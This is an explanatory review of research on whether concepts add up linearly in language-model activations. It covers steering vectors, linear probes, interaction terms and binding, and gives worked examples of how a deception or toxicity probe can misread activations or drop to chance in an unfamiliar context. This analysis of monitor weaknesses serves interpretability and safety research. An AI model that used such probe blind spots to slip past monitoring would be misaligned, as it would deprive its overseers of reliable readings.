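# How far concepts add up in activation space, and what this means for steering and monitoring language models

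## What it means for concepts to add up in activation space

For each token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers called an activation. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. Several popular methods for inspecting and controlling models assume that each concept in the text contributes its own vector and that the activation is the sum of these vectors. If this assumption is right, a monitor can look for deception regardless of the conversation's topic, and a developer can push a model towards honesty without also changing how polite it is.

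The transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, makes it natural to think of concepts as adding up. Its layers share a residual stream, a running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, the activation at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added up to that point. But the terms of this sum are the outputs of parts of the network, not concepts, and each part computes its output as a non-linear function of what it reads. A block may add something for a French question that it doesn't add for other French text or for questions in other languages. So although the residual stream is additive by construction, whether concepts add up is an empirical question.

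Three operations turn the picture into tools. To find a concept direction, researchers often take a difference of means: they run the model on prompts that contain the concept and on prompts that do not, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract. The subtraction keeps every difference between the groups, wanted or not. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on automating the choice of prompts, mentions length, syntax and answer format among the things that slip in this way. To read a concept, researchers use a linear probe, which computes

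score = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. To write a concept, researchers replace h with h + αv while the model runs. The vector v is the steering vector, often the same difference of means, and the steering coefficient α sets its strength.

### Where the assumption comes from

The idea that concepts add up is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig noticed that in the word vectors of a recurrent language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one gender vector separated both pairs. It soon became unclear how general this pattern was. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In 2022 Elhage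 and colleagues gave the assumption its current wording, that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 2 new papers using its name, "linear representation hypothesis", in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Steering of this kind became popular in 2023, through several methods that differ mainly in how they choose the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes these methods. Activation addition subtracts the activation for one prompt from the activation for a contrasting prompt and adds the difference at one token position. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), averages the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and adds the resulting vector at every position after the prompt. Representation engineering collects many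 difference vectors, finds the main axis along which they vary (their first principal component), and uses it both to classify activations and to steer the model.

The construction in these older papers is still in use. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues recovered 171 emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from mean differences, and steering along them shifted the model's answers in forced-choice tests, according to *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026). Such a result shows that adding one vector on its own has roughly the intended effect. It doesn't show what the vector does when another concept is strongly present, or when a second vector is added too.

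### Three claims under one name

Talk of concepts adding up usually runs together three claims that can fail separately:

1. *Additive activations.* An activation is a sum of concept vectors, and a concept contributes the same vector whatever else is in the text.
2. *Fixed readout.* One linear probe, with weights that never change, recovers a concept whatever else is present.
3. *Additive effects.* Adding two steering vectors changes the model's behaviour by the sum of the changes that each causes alone.

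Fixed linear probes can misread an activation even when it is an exact sum of concept vectors. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write the activation as Az, where z records how strongly each of m concepts is present and the columns of A are the concept vectors. They then work out how many dimensions the space needs for a decoder to recover z. If at most k concepts are present at a time, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a decoder of unrestricted form, but fixed linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). If the number of concepts present at once doubles, the unrestricted decoder needs about twice as many dimensions and the probes need close to four times as many. In a space of intermediate size, some linear probes would therefore misread activations that are exact sums.

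The reverse case matters more in practice, because the success of linear probes is standard evidence that concepts add up. A probe that classifies perfectly shows only that the two classes lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, which is called linear separability. It doesn't show that a linear formula can return the property's exact value, as a small example in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) demonstrates. Four items lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a property holds for the last two. A threshold at 2.5 sorts them without error, but no formula a·h + c, where h is the position, returns the values 0, 0, 1, 1, because returning 0 for the first two items forces a and c to be zero.

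Even with more data, accurate linear probes do not establish that concepts add up. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) construct grids of concept combinations in a plane, with any number of values per concept, that linear classifiers sort perfectly although no choice of per-concept vectors adds up to the points. They also prove that additivity follows under stricter conditions. Suppose a linear readout sees only some combinations of yes/no concepts in training, classifies all the others correctly, and assigns the same probabilities whichever permitted subset it saw. Under standard training by gradient descent, the activations must then be sums of concept vectors, with perpendicular directions for different concepts. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that exact agreement across subsets is an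 idealisation, and the pretrained vision encoders they measured fit the additive form only partly. As a rule of thumb, though, unchanged scores on unfamiliar combinations are much stronger evidence of additivity than probe accuracy on familiar ones.

Neither of the other claims implies that steering effects add. After a vector is added at one layer, the model runs further non-linear layers and then converts its final scores into probabilities. That conversion alone is enough to break additivity. Suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time, and two steering vectors each raise the log-odds of refusal by 2. Either vector alone raises the refusal rate from 50% to 88%. If their effects on the log-odds add exactly, both together raise it to 98%. The combined gain is 48 percentage points, although the separate gains sum to 76. A claim that steering effects add therefore needs to specify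 the scale, such as log-odds or probability.

Researchers who have looked closely at the linear representation hypothesis generally agree that it is several hypotheses. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version (models represent all features as directions) from a weak one (they represent some that way). The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features it doesn't cover. A third version, from Park and colleagues, makes three claims: all pairs of inputs that differ only in a concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They proved that these claims agree under a suitable choice of geometry, but only for the last layer, while experiments mostly find that probing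 and steering work best in the middle layers. The claim about adding a vector also considers only one vector at a time.

Lee and colleagues want every such claim to specify its model, layer, feature and dataset, and whether it concerns how the model forms a representation or how later computation uses that representation. The choice of feature alone can determine the result. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white" were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

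Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object. Both are stored as lists of the same length, so people compare them and swap them freely. But if the activation space is rescaled so that its first coordinate doubles, the first entry of a steering vector must also double, while the first weight of a probe must halve to keep its score the same. Whether the two point in the same direction therefore depends on a choice of units that papers seldom discuss. Steering strength also depends on scaling. Contrastive activation addition equalises the lengths of its vectors across behaviours and activation addition does not, so a coefficient of 2 changes the activations by a different amount under each method.

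### The interaction term

To test additivity one needs a number that is zero when it holds. For two yes/no concepts A and B, take the average activation in each of four conditions: neither present (h00), only A (h10), only B (h01) and both (h11). If the concepts add, the step from h00 to h11 is the A step plus the B step. What remains after subtracting both is the interaction term:

I = h11 − h10 − h01 + h00

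Suppose h00 = (0, 0), h10 = (2, 0) and h01 = (0, 1). Additivity predicts h11 = (2, 1). If the measured value is (1.5, 1.4), the measured value minus the prediction is I = (−0.5, 0.4), which is about 29% as long as the predicted vector.

The interaction term is also the amount by which one concept's vector changes when the other concept appears. Adding A moves the activation by (2, 0) when B is absent and by (1.5, 0.4) when B is present, and the difference between these two steps is again (−0.5, 0.4). In this example, the vector gets shorter and turns by about 15 degrees. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes directional linearity, in which a concept always moves the activation along the same line but by varying amounts, from additive linearity, in which the amount is fixed too. A concept whose vector kept its direction but doubled in length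 in some contexts would satisfy the usual statement of the hypothesis and still fail to add.

In the old word analogy, A is royalty, B is femaleness, and the four conditions are "man", "king", "woman" and "queen". The analogy's equation, king − queen = man − woman, is equivalent to I = 0.

In the example, a probe that uses only the first coordinate, with a threshold of 1, detects A correctly in all four conditions, and one that uses only the second coordinate, with a threshold of 0.5, detects B. Both concepts are perfectly separable even though they interact. The interaction also affects difference-of-means directions. If B is present in half the examples on each side of the contrast, the direction for A is (1.75, 0.2), which is A's vector when B is absent plus half of I. In general, the fraction of I included in the direction equals the fraction of examples containing B. The direction is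 therefore an average over contexts and may not be exactly right in any of them.

The formula also works with probe scores or behaviour in place of activations. In the refusal example above, the interaction is 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28 percentage points, but zero in log-odds.

Whether concepts add up also depends on what counts as a concept. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that if the sequence 2, 1, 7 were represented as the sum of one vector per digit, it would be indistinguishable from 2, 7, 1. Giving every combination of digit and position its own vector would fix this, but the vocabulary would be huge and would not show how "7 in second place" relates to "7 in third". Zhang and McCoy instead multiply a vector for the content with a vector for the role, then add up the products. On simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an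 object, this accounted for over 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. The same activations can therefore look additive when each content-role pair counts as one concept and strongly interacting when content and role count as separate concepts, so a finding of "no interaction" is always relative to a particular list of concepts.

### Overlap is not interaction

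Concepts can add perfectly without having perpendicular vectors. Their vectors are rarely perpendicular, and people often mistake this for evidence against additivity. Suppose the model is perfectly additive, and A and B have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.45 between them, so that they point partly in opposite directions. The activation with both present is the plain sum, and I is exactly zero. Yet a probe that measures along A's vector scores 1 when A is alone and 0.55 when B joins it, because B's vector contributes −0.45 in that direction. Someone who saw only the probe score might wrongly conclude that B suppresses A inside the model.

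To remove B's influence on the reading, one can choose probe weights that are perpendicular to B's vector but still give A a score of 1. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy", whose concept vectors overlap. Each probe reads its own concept perfectly because it is perpendicular to the other's vector. They also prove that concept vectors can point in almost the same direction and remain readable, provided the vectors and probes can be long enough. A fixed readout requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' vectors. The cosine between two concept vectors, which papers routinely report, doesn't show whether this condition holds.

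Interaction is harder to remove. Choosing probe weights perpendicular to one interaction term likewise removes that term's effect on the probe. But interaction terms arise from pairs of concepts, and a thousand concepts form almost half a million pairs.

Concept vectors can overlap because their meanings are related or because the space has too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular. A space with d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. Storing more concept directions than the space has dimensions is called superposition. It works because any one text involves few concepts. When a probe measures along one concept's vector, each other concept present shifts the score in proportion to its overlap with that vector. If at most k concepts are present, each at full strength, and no overlap exceeds μ,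 the total error stays below k·μ. For example, twenty concepts with overlaps of up to 0.01 can shift a score by at most 0.2. Garg and colleagues show that under this kind of sparsity, the number of concepts a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

Real overlaps can be much larger than 0.01. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google with 5,376-dimensional activations. The cosines between pairs average only 0.032, but their standard deviation is 0.281, about twenty times the 0.014 expected for random directions in a space of that size. Many of the 500 concepts come from shared categories, so some of this overlap surely reflects related meanings rather than crowding. The cause makes little difference for a monitor, because at a cosine of 0.28 a single unrelated concept can move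 a naive probe by more than a quarter of its scale.

The claim that models use superposition is still a hypothesis. Its best-known sign is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons. The main tool researchers have built on the idea is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Critics have long complained that the vectors in these dictionaries change with the dictionary's size and training data, which would be odd if a true list of concept vectors existed.

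Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) answer that complaint in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sparse sums and inputs cover enough combinations, the dictionary is essentially unique, in the sense that any smaller dictionary that is still exact must sometimes use at least twice as many vectors to describe an input. They also predict that small dictionaries will recover the most common true vectors and that larger ones will keep them. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries.

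This supports additive activations more strongly than the critics would have expected, but only indirectly. The test measures whether dictionary entries persist and doesn't compare a joint activation with the sum of its parts. A sparse autoencoder can also easily accommodate an interaction between A and B by using a dictionary entry for the combination. Its output would still be a sum, with one term for A, one for B and a third for their interaction.

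## How additive the activations themselves are

To measure additivity for concepts with more than two values, researchers cross two factors, such as a word and its grammatical class, and average the activations for every combination. They then split each average M into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

The vector μ is the overall mean. The word effect α(i) is the step from μ to word i's mean across classes, and the class effect β(c) is the step from μ to class c's mean across words. The remainder γ(i, c) is specific to the combination of word i and class c, and it is zero everywhere if the two factors add. Studies usually report each part's share of the variance, which is its squared length summed over all combinations and divided by the total.

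An interaction can be sizeable even if it accounts for a small share of the variance. In the earlier numerical example, where adding B turned A's vector by about 15 degrees, the interaction accounts for only 2% of the variance. With two yes/no concepts, γ is a quarter as long as the interaction term, and the variance calculation squares that length, which makes the share smaller still.

The leftover can also be large when the interaction is tiny. An average over a dozen sentences contains sampling noise, which ends up in γ. If researchers fit the sum to single activations instead, the effects of everything unlabelled in the text, such as topic, style and length, count as unexplained too. Half the variance can therefore be unexplained whether the interaction is strong or absent.

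### Words as nouns and verbs

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful measurement in language models. They used six small models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three were OPT models trained on BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words of the kind children encounter, and three were Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text. From 41,095 annotated English sentences, they took 78 words, such as "walk", that occur at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb. They also took 49 nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and at least ten times as an object.

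To remove noise, they split the occurrences of each word in each class into two halves, ran the decomposition on each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates. A real effect points the same way in both halves, while the noise in the two halves is unrelated and averages out. They checked this on simulated activations whose interaction share they had set. With 24 occurrences per combination and at least 768 dimensions, the median estimate for a true share of 10% was 10.07%, and nearly all estimates for a true share of zero were below 1%.

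At the final layer of the six models, the shares were:

| Contrast | Models | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | BabyLM | 81–84% | 5–7% | 10–13% |
| Noun or verb | Pythia | 66–69% | 8–10% | 24–25% |
| Subject or object | BabyLM | 89–90% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
| Subject or object | Pythia | 83–84% | 7–8% | 9% |

The sum of a word effect and a class effect thus accounts for at least three quarters of the variance between the averages, but most of that is the word effect. For extracting a "verb direction", it is more useful to compare the class effect with the interaction. When a word changes from noun to verb, its activation moves by a step shared across words plus a step specific to that word. The shares imply that the shared step makes up only about 25% to 40% of the squared length of the total move. A verb direction computed from all 78 words would therefore match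 the average move but describe the moves of most individual words poorly.

The interaction was almost absent at the input, where the model has not yet processed the context, and grew over the layers. Within each family, model size made little difference. The Pythia models, trained on about a hundred times as much text as the BabyLM models, had roughly twice the interaction on nouns and verbs. The two families also differ in other ways, so the amount of text may not be the cause, but these results don't suggest that interactions fade as models learn more.

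Nouns and verbs follow different words, so Houghton and colleagues tested how much of the interaction comes from the preceding word. Predicting each activation from that of the preceding word accounted for only 8% to 21% of the interaction. To check whether the interaction contains information about class, they removed the shared class direction and trained a probe on what was left, for each word separately. In the largest model of each family, the probe still told noun uses from verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Removing a concept's average direction evidently leaves information about the concept in the activations.

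To test whether these interactions come from English or from the network, the same researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on an artificial language of 60 word forms and four classes. They controlled how much word, class and interaction affected the next token. Even when the language had no interaction, non-linear networks developed a detectable one in 45% of runs, where chance would produce 5%. But its median share was just 0.56% in the widest networks. Purely linear networks cannot develop an interaction from additive input. Most of the 10–25% in the language models therefore probably reflects English, where the verb "book" has little to do with the noun. A transformer stacks many non-linear layers, though, so an experiment with a single layer may understate what the architecture contributes.

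### A poor fit with little interaction

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) report a result that looks much worse for additivity. They study a system that writes reviews with four chosen attributes: sentiment, gender (as a style of writing), cuisine and tense. An encoder built on a frozen language model turns each training review into a code of 128 numbers, 32 for each attribute, and a generator learns to write from the code. In an appendix, they approximate each code as the mean code plus one offset for each of its attribute values. This explains 31.7% of the variance in the codes when the encoder is built on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 38.3% with GPT-2 Medium (355 million) and 47.6% with Llama 3.2 1B.

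They blame the encoder rather than interactions between the attributes. One of their two reasons is that the dataset contains all combinations equally often, so the attributes are statistically independent. This is a bad argument because the labels can be independent whether or not the vectors add, and balanced data are best for detecting an interaction.

Their other, much better reason is that reviews with identical attributes get quite different codes because they differ in wording and style. In GPT-2 Medium, the average standard deviation was 0.43 among reviews with the same four attributes and 0.33 between the means of different combinations. The standard deviations for the three encoders imply that differences between combinations make up roughly 32%, 37% and 50% of the variance. No formula based only on the attributes can explain more than that, and the additive fit explains about that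 much. So nearly everything that depends on the attributes seems to be additive, and the unexplained variance comes mostly from unlabelled content.

Another test also suggests that attributes combine additively. To write a review with requested attributes, the system predicts a code from the labels. Bing and Shao added interaction terms to one such predictor, which should have helped if interactions mattered. On combinations missing from training, the generated text matched the requested attributes less often with these terms than without them (57.7% against 59.1% for GPT-2 Medium, and 60.2% against 69.5% for Llama).

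The encoder's training rewarded it for making each attribute readable from its own 32 numbers and penalised it for letting the attributes overlap. Nobody trains the residual stream of an ordinary chat model that way, so the encoder's good result is not evidence that language models in general behave the same way.

### The same concept in different settings

Vision models allow a harder test, because one concept can take forms that look almost nothing alike. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether going from "two" to "three" changes the activations in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. In each of these settings, they paired images of two with images of three that had similar activations, and averaged the differences between their activations to get a direction. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the individual differences,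 both in the same setting and in the others. They did this for 46 image encoders and ten concepts.

The direction for two-to-three beat a random baseline in 100% of tests within a setting but only 46.9% across settings. For all ten concepts together, the figures were 99.1% within a setting and 52.2% across settings. Transfer across settings varied widely by concept, from 99.3% of tests for dog-to-horse to 18.3% for dry-to-wet. It worked best where the visual cue stays the same, as the shape of a horse does in photographs and sketches.

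Additivity depended heavily on the training method. In a vision transformer trained to classify labelled images, the two-to-three cosines were 0.45 to 0.59 within settings and at most 0.05 across them, so directions from different settings were nearly perpendicular. If two perpendicular directions have the same length, the interaction term between number and setting is about 1.4 times as long as either of them, so additivity fails completely here. In CLIP, which learns from captioned images, all cross-setting cosines were above the baseline, but they were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within settings. In SigLIP, a newer model of the same type, the cross-setting cosines were 0.17 to 0.54.

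Captions may help because they use the same word, "three", for fingers and digits. Language models have that advantage for any concept the text names, so they may well do better than image encoders here. The advantage is less clear for concepts like deception, which the text rarely names.

### Concepts that do not fit on a line

A sum of one vector per concept can't fully describe the activations, for two structural reasons. One is that some concepts need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse-autoencoder vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In both models, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group, and the months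 did the same in another.

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude might be reducible. A circular feature is irreducible, because each coordinate constrains the other however one turns the axes.

Moving one day ahead on the circle is a rotation of about 51 degrees, and adding a fixed vector can't produce that rotation for all seven days. If Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same step to Thursday, at 154 degrees, gives a point at 136 degrees, which is back towards Wednesday and 76% further from the centre than any of the days. Friday is at 206 degrees.

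This doesn't prevent the day from adding to everything else in the text. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is still a sum, with each term a point in a space of one or a few dimensions. "Friday" and "Paris" could then add perfectly. The starting day and the number of days to move don't add if we treat them as two concepts.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers rather than by rotating the circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a prompt like "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. The circle is present at the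 position of the month's name, but at the position where the model produces the answer, it appears only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 has combined the two inputs. Engels and colleagues had presented intervention experiments as evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B compute with these circles.

Layer 18 also shows how quickly additivity can disappear. Just before that layer's feed-forward block, Feucht and colleagues could replace the month alone or the number of months alone, and the model gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. After the block, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points. The model represents the sum on circles too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as suits ordinary decimal numbers. Placing a sum on a circle requires an interaction, since

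cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

and the right-hand side consists of products of the two inputs. Two concepts can therefore sit side by side at one layer and be thoroughly mixed at the next.

Numbers also have a more complicated shape than a sum would give them. Earlier work placed them on a helix, which is additive because it combines a straight line for the number's size with a circle for a repeating part such as the last digit. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared the helix with other shapes in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B during two-digit addition and multiplication. They fitted shapes in 1,457 cases, each a combination of model, task, layer, arithmetic concept and preprocessing. A "ribbon" fitted best in 1,208 cases, a torus in 230, and the plain helix in 2. A ribbon or a torus was the best fit in all 338 comparisons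 with the strongest statistical support.

The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the number. Its formula adds products of the line and the circle to the helix's formula, so preferring the ribbon to the helix means that the size of a number and its repeating part interact. But with thousands of arithmetic problems to fit, the statistical support for the ribbon can be overwhelming even if these products are small.

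Kumar and colleagues also found that the shape researchers see when probing for one concept often comes from a related concept. For example, the final 1 in 23 × 17 = 391 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit of the answer may be detecting the 21. When the team removed such related concepts from the activations, 81% of 1,330 shapes lost support or gained none, and the team classed these as inherited. This complicates any test of additivity, because two concepts that researchers label separately may be the same thing in the model.

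### Which colour goes with which shape

The other structural problem is binding, which means representing which properties belong to which object. The sum of the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" is the same for a picture of a red square and a blue circle as for a picture of a red circle and a blue square, just as a sum of digit vectors is the same for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey the proposed solutions. In matrix binding, the network multiplies each object by a matrix that depends on its position before adding:

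r = Ax + By

In r = Ax + By, x is the vector for the first object, y is the vector for the second, and A and B are fixed matrices. With x = red + square and y = blue + circle, swapping the shapes changes r by (A − B)(circle − square). A plain sum is the special case A = B, where the change is zero. When A and B differ, the two pictures get different activations. Something like this is natural for a transformer, because each attention head multiplies what it reads from other tokens by its own matrix before adding the result to the residual stream.

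With matrix binding, activations are still sums, but a concept no longer has a single vector. "Red" has the vector A·red in the first object and B·red in the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features and describe how they could cause trouble. Suppose v is the model's vector for toxic content, and a layer uses a matrix A to add information about the previous token to the current one. Someone who trains a toxicity probe on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word, may obtain Av instead of v. The probe works well, but subtracting Av to make the model less toxic leaves v in place, and v may matter more for the next word. They present this as a conjecture, though it would explain why several studies had found that the best vector for predicting a behaviour was different from the best vector for changing it.

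The filler-role proposal that Zhang and McCoy tested multiplies a content vector (the filler) by a role vector to give a table with one entry for every pair of coordinates. Multiplying this table by the role vector returns the filler, up to a scale factor. If each vector has n entries, the table has n², far too many for an activation, so the model would have to compress it. If the compression is linear, a filler in a given role contributes a matrix for that role times the filler's vector. The filler-role proposal, as Zhang and McCoy fit it, is therefore a form of matrix binding.

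Another possibility would be harder for linear methods to detect. According to Feng and Steinhardt, whose work Wattenberg and Viégas discuss, some models may bind two tokens by giving both the same identifying vector, somewhat like a shared key in a database. The vector could be different in every text, and only the match between tokens would carry meaning, so a probe would have no fixed direction to learn.

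Across these studies, additive fits do best when each pair of content and role counts as a single concept. Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and fitted each activation as a sum of three vectors, for the subject, the verb and the object. The fit explained over 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models, which produce one vector per sentence for uses such as search, compared with over 60% in the generative models Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The template gives exactly one sentence for each combination of subject, verb and object, so unlabelled differences in wording can't explain the remaining variance. Unless the fitting fell short, the unexplained variance in the generative models comes from interactions between the concepts. On this evidence, a plain sum describes embedding models well and generative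 models only moderately well, and the fit could easily be worse on longer or messier text.

The same activations look far more additive when reconstructed with a sparse autoencoder. Zhang and McCoy built one with an entry for each pair of word and role, and it reproduced 98% to 99% of the variance in the three language models. The additive fit uses the same vector for "actor as subject" in every sentence, whereas the autoencoder can adjust the strengths of its entries for each activation. It can therefore reproduce much of what a fixed sum misses, even without separate entries for combinations of pairs.

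A moderate fit may still be good enough for some purposes. Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the fitted vectors could stand in for real activations. They gave language models a sentence in the active voice and the start of its passive version, which the models had to complete with the subject of the first sentence. They then added the fitted difference between that subject and another one to an activation, and measured how far the answer changed. They compared this with the standard experiment, which replaces the activation with the corresponding one from a sentence with the other subject. Across layers and token positions, the two effects correlated at 0.9998 or higher. For swapping one noun in a simple sentence, the additive part of the activation seems to be nearly all that the rest of the model uses.

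## How interaction terms mislead a linear probe

An interaction that hardly affects a model's output can still make a linear probe unreliable. Training gives weight to anything that separates the labelled examples. If a second concept stays constant across those examples, its interaction with the probed concept also separates them, so the probe's weights will include the interaction.

### A worked example

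Let a and b be two yes/no concepts, coded as +1 and −1. For instance, a could record whether a statement is true and b whether it is about medicine. Suppose the activations follow

h = s·a·e1 + s·b·e2 + t·a·b·e3

where e1, e2 and e3 are perpendicular directions of length 1. Each concept has a vector of length s, and t is the length of the interaction. (With this coding, the interaction term I from earlier equals 4t·e3.)

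Now suppose a developer collects training examples only where b = −1. The mean activation is (s, −s, −t) when a = +1 and (−s, −s, t) when a = −1, so a difference-of-means probe for a has weights along

w = (s, 0, −t)

The probe's score is w·h = s²a − t²ab. In training, where b = −1, this equals (s² + t²)a, so the interaction strengthens the signal. In the new context, where b = +1, the score equals (s² − t²)a, so the interaction weakens the signal by the same amount.

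We can turn this into accuracy by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension. The noise in the score then has a standard deviation of 0.5·√(s² + t²), which is 0.56 when s = 1 and t = 0.5. The signal is 1.25 in training and 0.75 in the new context, so accuracy falls from 98.7% to 91.0% and the probe makes about seven times as many errors.

In the table, s = 1 and t varies. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

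| t | Cosine between a's vectors in the two contexts | Accuracy in training (b = −1) | Accuracy where b = +1 | AUROC where b = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 0.971 |
| 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.38 | over 99.9% | 8% | 0.025 |

As the interaction grows, the probe's accuracy rises in the training context and falls in the new one, reaching chance at t = s. Beyond that point, it gets most cases in the new context wrong. Held-out examples from the training context would not show the problem. They would make the worse probe look better, since w scores higher on them than weights along e1 alone, which score 97.7% in both contexts.

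An interaction doesn't need to be unusually large to do this. At t = 0.5 it accounts for 11% of the variance between the four averages, near the bottom of the 10–25% range that Houghton and colleagues measured for nouns and verbs. But a context factor with only two values is the worst case, because the interaction must point in opposite directions in the two contexts. With dozens of contexts whose interactions point in unrelated directions, moving the probe to a new context removes the interaction's contribution to the signal without reversing it, so accuracy in the example would fall from 98.7% to about 96%.

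### Telling a shifted threshold from a changed direction

Suppose instead that the two concepts add perfectly but b's vector overlaps with the probe's weights. Changing b then shifts every score by the same amount. If it raises them all by 1.25 in the example, the average negative case lands on the threshold and the probe flags half of the negatives. Accuracy drops to about 75%, lower than the 91% caused by the interaction. But the order of the scores within the new context hasn't changed, so AUROC there is still 0.999, and raising the threshold by 1.25 fully restores the probe's accuracy.

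Computing AUROC separately within each context distinguishes a purely additive shift, which doesn't change it, from an interaction along the probe's weights, which does. Pooling the contexts would hide this difference, because an additive shift also lowers the pooled AUROC.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) draws the same distinction using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse human judgements. The theory separates a judge's criterion (how readily they say yes) from their sensitivity (how well they tell the two classes apart). Shifting the criterion can't make sensitivity negative, so if sensitivity is negative, the evidence itself must rank the two classes in the wrong order.

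An AUROC between 0.5 and its old value is harder to interpret. The new context might contain more noise, or the model might not represent the concept there. Training a fresh probe in the new context helps to rule out the second possibility. If the fresh probe does well, the information is present but the old weights don't detect it. Comparing the old probe's average scores for positive and negative cases helps to rule out extra noise, because under additivity the gap between these averages is the same in every context, however noisy the scores are.

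An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove additivity either. The interaction may be perpendicular to this probe's weights, or the classes may be so far apart that the probe can still separate them when the gap is much smaller. If the noise in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, AUROC would be almost exactly 1 in both contexts, even though the gap shrinks by 40%.

### Interactions between arbitrary features

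The product ab shows whether a and b match, and so does their exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the two holds. We can therefore test for an interaction by checking whether a linear probe can read XOR. If the two concepts add, the probe's scores for "both" and "neither" must have the same sum as its scores for "only a" and "only b". The probe then can't read XOR, because it would have to give negative scores to the first pair and positive scores to the second.

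Researchers have disputed how common such interactions are. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had suggested that language models often make XORs of features linearly readable, even without an obvious use for them. Samuel Marks found this absurd and ran experiments in January 2024 to refute it, but the results supported Shah.

Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", half of them negated with "not". Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". The statements therefore varied in three features, which were the speaker's name, the presence of "not", and whether the statement was true. Marks trained probes on the layer-14 activation at the final full stop, using 80% of the data, and tested them on the rest. The probes could read every XOR Marks tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including "Alice" XOR "not", which no sensible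 computation seems to need. The result was the same for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

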